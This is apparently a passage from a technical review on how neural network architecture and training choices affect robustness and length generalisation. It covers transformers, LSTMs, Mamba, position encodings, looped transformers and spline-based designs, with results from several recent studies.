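Growing the models by copying layers barely changed validation loss but raised accuracy on word problems by 8 to 11 points. The effect depended on which layers the researchers copied. In models with about a billion parameters, an older method that copies the last layers brought no improvement. Copying the middle layers also makes the finished network's blocks resemble one another, much as if it applied one block repeatedly. Saunshi and colleagues suspect that this similarity helps with reasoning. If they are right, a training method gave one architecture an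 inductive bias typical of another.

Optimiser settings may also matter more after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the weight decay that gave the lowest pre-training loss was not always the best choice for later fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In three of five groups of models, some models with lower pre-training loss were less accurate after fine-tuning than others with higher loss. *LLMs on the Line* compared only two values of weight decay and did not fine-tune its models.

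### Question answering with three kinds of transformer

An earlier, less controlled survey, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, reached a similar conclusion about architecture. It covered more than 350 transformers with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The in-distribution test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 shifted tests used other sources, including Amazon reviews, school exams and medical articles.

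The survey compares three kinds of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT read the whole text at once, decoder-only models such as GPT-2 read from left to right, and encoder-decoder models combine the two. When the researchers fine-tuned all three in the same way, by adding a layer that marks the answer in the passage, the models followed the same trend. Size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness among the fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models.

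How the models were adapted to the task made a larger difference. Models given only instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, were well above the trend. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 raised their SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from examples in the prompt, but the two scored about the same on the shifted tests.

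The three kinds of transformer were pre-trained on different data, so differences in data could have cancelled out an effect of architecture. They also all use attention and resemble one another more than Llama resembles Mamba. The result is therefore good evidence that these variants need not differ in robustness, but weak evidence about other architectures.

### Predicting robustness from the weights

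A study from October 2026 appears to give architecture a larger role. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tried to predict how much accuracy a model loses under a shift by looking only at its weights. They used statistics such as the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is calculated from its singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions:

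stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) ÷ (largest squared singular value)

A matrix with singular values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. One with values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.2, because one direction dominates.

The study divides 116 models for text, images, sound, proteins and other data into 15 groups by architecture and pre-training strategy. When Bae and colleagues used one statistic for all models, the average strength of its correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.245. The average rose to 0.478 when they chose the best statistic for each of four strategies, to 0.745 when they chose it for each of eight architectures, and to 0.824 when they chose it for each of the 15 groups. Within the groups, the correlation strength for the number of parameters alone was 0.686.

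These figures don't show that architecture matters more than strategy. Dividing the models into more groups, each with its own best statistic, tends to raise the correlation even if the groups are arbitrary. The groups also had different shifted tests. And a correlation within a group can't show whether one architecture is more robust than another, because it only concerns which models in that group are more fragile.

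The groups are also very small. The largest has 16 models, nine of the 15 have seven or fewer, and the Mamba group has five. With five models, a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, occurs by chance 13% of the time. Choosing the best of seven unrelated statistics would raise that to 63%. The real probability is probably lower, because the statistics overlap and Bae and colleagues used theory to narrow the choice. But they also left out several models that broke the pattern of their group, including two small protein models and a compressed version of BERT, which makes the remaining correlations look stronger.

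Bae and colleagues recorded predictions for three new model families before testing them, and the direction was correct for all three. One test, on models of brain recordings, used 11 models and gave a correlation of 0.82. The other two tests each compared only two models, and the larger model was more robust in both, as predicted.

The study shows that training data can greatly change how a transformer's weights relate to its robustness. A higher average stable rank was correlated with a larger loss of accuracy among transformers trained to fill in missing words (0.81), but with a smaller loss among those trained to fill in missing parts of proteins (−0.89). Both groups had the same type of architecture and the same objective, yet a rule for judging robustness from the weights of one group would have ranked the models in the other in nearly reverse order.

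## Tests of rule learning and longer inputs

Llama and Mamba had nearly identical loss curves, but average loss on short questions does not show which rule a network has learned. Researchers can find out by training networks on data that two rules fit equally well, then testing them on inputs where the rules disagree. Artificial tasks suit this design because researchers can control which rules fit the data.

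### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

counting rule: true if o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

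Both rules label "(())" true and "(()" false. The string ")(" has equal counts, so the counting rule labels it true. But its first bracket has no earlier bracket to close, so the nesting rule labels it false. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, and the OOD test contained only strings like ")(". A network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% on this test, and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

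The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state after each one. Learned gates control how much of the old state the LSTM keeps and how much new information it adds.

Among networks with at least 99% ID accuracy, every LSTM scored above 60% on the OOD test, so none followed the counting rule. The 270 transformers had two main clusters of scores, one near 0% and a smaller one around 90%. In total, 66 of them (24.4%) followed the counting rule completely. The result depended strongly on depth:

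| Layers | Transformers | OOD accuracy of 0% | OOD accuracy of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Another 18 one-layer transformers labelled the OOD strings by their first symbol alone, which gives a score of about 55%, so a score just above 60% is weak evidence that an LSTM fully learned the nesting rule. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 parameters compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the architectures, because three-layer transformers followed the counting rule more often than two-layer ones.

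Architecture changed how likely a model was to learn each rule, but it did not always determine which rule the model learned. With the same architecture and settings, changing only the random starting weights or only the order of the training examples could change OOD accuracy by more than 90 points. The underdetermination argument predicts this kind of variation.

Training also affected which rule the networks learned. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in one-layer and three-layer transformers, but the nesting rule more common in two-layer ones. Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so well after their in-distribution accuracy had levelled off, so stopping training earlier could have changed which rule they followed.

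Li and colleagues found a similar split among 79 transformers that they trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so moving the first auxiliary to the front gave the same question as moving the main auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "The dog that has barked does wait", where the first auxiliary is "has" and the main auxiliary is "does". On such sentences, the transformers again formed one cluster for each rule.

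### Longer inputs and state tracking

Testing a model on inputs longer than any in training can also show whether it learned a general rule or one that works only for familiar lengths. Researchers call success on such inputs length generalisation. Many of these tests require state tracking, which means updating a record as new information arrives.

The simplest example is parity, where the task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Let the state s be 0 for even and 1 for odd, starting at 0. Each new digit x changes the state as follows:

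sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ + xₜ) mod 2

For the string 1011, the state goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, returns to 0 and ends at 1, so the answer is "odd". The same update works for a string of any length. A recurrent network applies one learned update at every step, so its structure matches this solution. An ordinary transformer processes all the digits together in a fixed number of layers and can fit the training data by learning a different solution for each length.

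Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, ran the best-known early comparison, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need. Parity needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, from which the last item stored is the first to come out, and duplicating a string needs a tape that allows access to any position. The researchers therefore also tested recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. They trained every network on lengths up to 40 and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500:

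| Task | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 52.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Sort symbols | 27.9% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% |

Guessing gives 50% on the first three tasks and 20% on sorting. On parity, the transformer scored barely above guessing and 48 points below the recurrent networks, a far larger gap than most gaps between modern image architectures. But the ranking depended on the task. The transformer beat the plain recurrent network by 64 points on sorting, where input order does not matter.

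The training program generated new examples continually, so a shortage of data within the training lengths cannot explain the failures. Each score is the best from ten random seeds and, for transformers, five ways of representing position. The scores therefore show whether an architecture ever succeeded under this training method, but not how reliably. Delétang and colleagues also point out that an architecture that failed a task might still be able to solve it with weights that their training did not find.

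### One update or many solutions

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used more than 200,000 training runs to study how much data each architecture needs to learn such tasks, even within the training lengths. Their main task is to add numbers and find the remainder after dividing the sum by m, which is the parity task when m is 2.

The training examples also came in three formats. The first gave only the final answer for each input. The second listed the running totals after the complete input, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps. The third, an aligned format, put each running total at the same position as the digit that produced it. For 1011, the running totals are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

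The table gives the smallest number of training examples that was enough to learn parity on inputs of length up to 20. It also gives accuracy on inputs of twice the maximum training length, after training on the largest data set available. Accuracy is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training format | Transformer, examples needed | Transformer, double length | LSTM, examples needed | LSTM, double length |
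|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Not learned | 0.00 | 64 | 1.00 |
| Totals after the input | 744 | 0.00 | 13,400 | 0.00 |
| Totals aligned with the input | 2,000 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.00 |

The transformer failed on longer inputs in every training format. The LSTM succeeded in some formats, but when the totals came after the input, it had to reproduce the whole series from its fixed-size state and failed on longer strings. The LSTM architecture therefore had an advantage only with some kinds of training data.

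Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the difference by whether a network reuses one solution across lengths. They measure this with a sharing factor:

κ = (total examples needed to learn each length with a separate network) ÷ (examples needed to learn all lengths with one network)

Suppose a network needs 100 examples to learn each of three lengths separately. If one network can learn all three from 150 examples in total, κ is 300/150, or 2, which suggests that learning one length helps with the others. A value near 1 suggests that the network learns a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 suggests that learning one length interferes with learning the others.

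For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformer's κ was 0.28 with chain of thought, meaning that one transformer needed more than three times as many examples to learn all the lengths as separate transformers for each length needed in total. For LSTMs, κ was well above 1 when they were trained on final answers alone or on aligned totals, but close to 1 with chain of thought. High κ was associated with success on longer inputs.

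The sharing factor is indirect evidence because it measures data requirements and does not identify the computation inside the network. Each data requirement comes from the best of 15 runs, five seeds for each of three learning rates. Differences in model size are unlikely to explain the result, because the dimensions of the main transformer and LSTM imply about 4.7 million weights in each, and smaller versions showed similar trends.

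Mamba also carries a state forward, but it shared far less across lengths than the LSTM did. It shared somewhat more than the transformer in two formats. Another state-space model, in which each input could mix all the entries of the state, behaved more like the LSTM. For parity, such a model can represent "even" and "odd" as two entries and swap them whenever it reads a 1. Mamba rescales each entry separately, so it cannot make that swap.

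### Position encodings and data format

Changes to the transformer or its training can improve length generalisation. Self-attention alone does not represent the order of tokens, so most transformers add a position encoding. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, each by an angle that depends on its token's position, so their match depends on the distance between the tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores as distance increases.

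*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares two position encodings in the same small transformer. The task was to output the token from three places earlier, and training inputs were at most 16 tokens long. At length 48, accuracy was 100% with rotary encoding and 37% with a learned absolute encoding, which had no trained vectors for positions beyond the training length.

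On the algorithmic tasks in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), however, ALiBi was the most accurate in most settings, while rotary encoding performed close to the lowest possible score beyond the training length. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) offers an explanation based on the distance from which a network must retrieve information. This distance is always three in the shift task, but it grows with the length of the string in the copying task, where nearly every encoding fails.

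Although position encoding is part of the architecture, the choice of which positions a network is trained on is part of the training method. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) trains networks on randomly sampled positions, including values they would otherwise first encounter on longer inputs. This improved ALiBi on every task tested, but ALiBi with random sampling was still less effective than no position encoding on copying, reversing and addition.

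The order of the output also affects how hard a rule is to learn. In the sum 58 + 67 = 125, the first digit of the answer depends on carries from both columns. If the network writes the answer backwards, as 521, each digit depends only on one column and the previous carry. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* that reversing the answer allows a much simpler program for addition. They also warn that such formats depend on the task and may not exist for every problem, and that written reasoning steps can hurt if the steps are hard to compute.

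### Repeating the same layers

Fan and colleagues changed the architecture and the training method together. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a longer input without extra parameters. Each loop can process one more digit in a parity task, or shift the string by one place in a copying task, so that longer distances are covered by repeating the same shift. Building this repetition into the network is a case of algorithmic alignment.

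The researchers trained on strings of up to about 20 digits and told the network how many loops each training example needed. On parity, the looped transformer was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 digits. On addition and copying, it was still almost perfect at ten digits beyond the training range, where ordinary transformers failed. A version that always used 20 loops beat ordinary transformers on some tasks but did worse than the one with a variable number. The difference between the two looped versions may not be due only to the number of loops, because the fixed version produced its answer one token at a time and the variable version produced the whole answer at once.

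*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks could combine known facts in longer chains than those seen in training. Ordinary transformers struggled, but looped ones could handle longer chains if they ran more loops at test time. Too many loops made the predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines why this success has limits. It compares two looped transformer set-ups, one from Fan and colleagues that ties the number of loops to the input length, and one from Kohli and colleagues that varies the number independently of length. On a task that follows links between entities, the first set-up generalised to longer inputs in all six configurations, and the second in only three. The set-ups differ in several details of architecture and training, so the cause of this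 gap is unclear.

On very long inputs, the internal state deteriorated and the networks rarely recovered from a mistake. If each step has an error probability h and the network never recovers, the chance of completing K steps correctly is (1 − h)ᴷ. When h is 2%, that chance is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50. In one test, Liang and colleagues took the state from a run on a shorter version of the same input and inserted it into a run of length 30. Accuracy on the next steps rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, which suggests that the damaged state was a main cause of the failure.

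Fan and colleagues' results also show that a correct answer on a longer input does not prove that the network followed the intended steps. One task repeatedly multiplies a state by a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and the multiplier is 10, the states 3 and 8 both become 31, so a network can give the right final answer without having tracked which of the two states came before. Such shortcuts are not available when M is prime. Their set-up generalised for every composite M tested, but for only one of three prime values.

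### Fitting the architecture to the task

A looped transformer suits tasks that repeat a step. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether one transformer design could suit many kinds of task. They replaced the transformer's main non-linear functions with splines, which are curves made of short straight pieces, and adjusted their shape for each data set. They used one part of the data to train the weights and another to shape the splines. They then fixed the splines and trained new networks from scratch.

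On small algorithmic tasks, networks with the new designs learned four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster than standard transformers. The new designs could also greatly improve accuracy, and on some tasks they removed large differences between networks trained with different random seeds. Architecture can therefore affect how much the seed matters, as well as which rule a network is most likely to learn.

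To test length generalisation, the researchers trained networks to copy strings of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely, ALiBi helped somewhat, and ALiBi with splines did better still. But the researchers had shaped the splines using strings of up to 15 symbols, so the architecture contained information about strings longer than any the final networks trained on. A suitable architecture therefore helps, but part of the benefit came from extra data.

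The improvements on algorithmic tasks rarely transferred. A design tuned for one task often did worse than a standard transformer on another, except when the tasks were closely related, such as addition with ordinary and reversed digits. On English text and computer code, the gains were much smaller but transferred well. For children's stories, next-token prediction accuracy changed by −0.1 to +2.4 points across model sizes.

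These results are evidence against the idea that the standard transformer is the best design for every task. Teney and colleagues tuned each design on one data set at a time, so the results leave open whether a single architecture could do well on all the tasks. As a next step, they suggest optimising a design for several tasks together.

### From small tasks to large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with large language models, and most learned only one task. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less in larger models, but not to disappear. Delétang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that their results might imply hard limits on what scaling can achieve, but their main experiments required networks trained on short strings to answer directly.

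Large models learn from texts of many lengths, so inputs that would be unusually long in a small experiment may be familiar to them. How much data they need could then matter more than how well they extrapolate. In the parity experiments with aligned totals, raising the maximum length from 5 to 30 increased the number of examples the transformer needed from 27 to 11,700, while the number the LSTM needed fell from 4 to 2. If similar differences exist in large models, architecture could affect which rules they learn from limited examples, even when the test lengths are familiar. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this, and they note that their artificial tasks leave out much of the complexity of real ones.

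In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), training a transformer on a related task alongside the main one improved its length generalisation on the main task. This transfer was stronger with rotary encoding than with no position encoding, although earlier work on single tasks had often favoured no encoding. A ranking of architectures based on isolated tasks may therefore change when models learn related tasks together, as large language models do.
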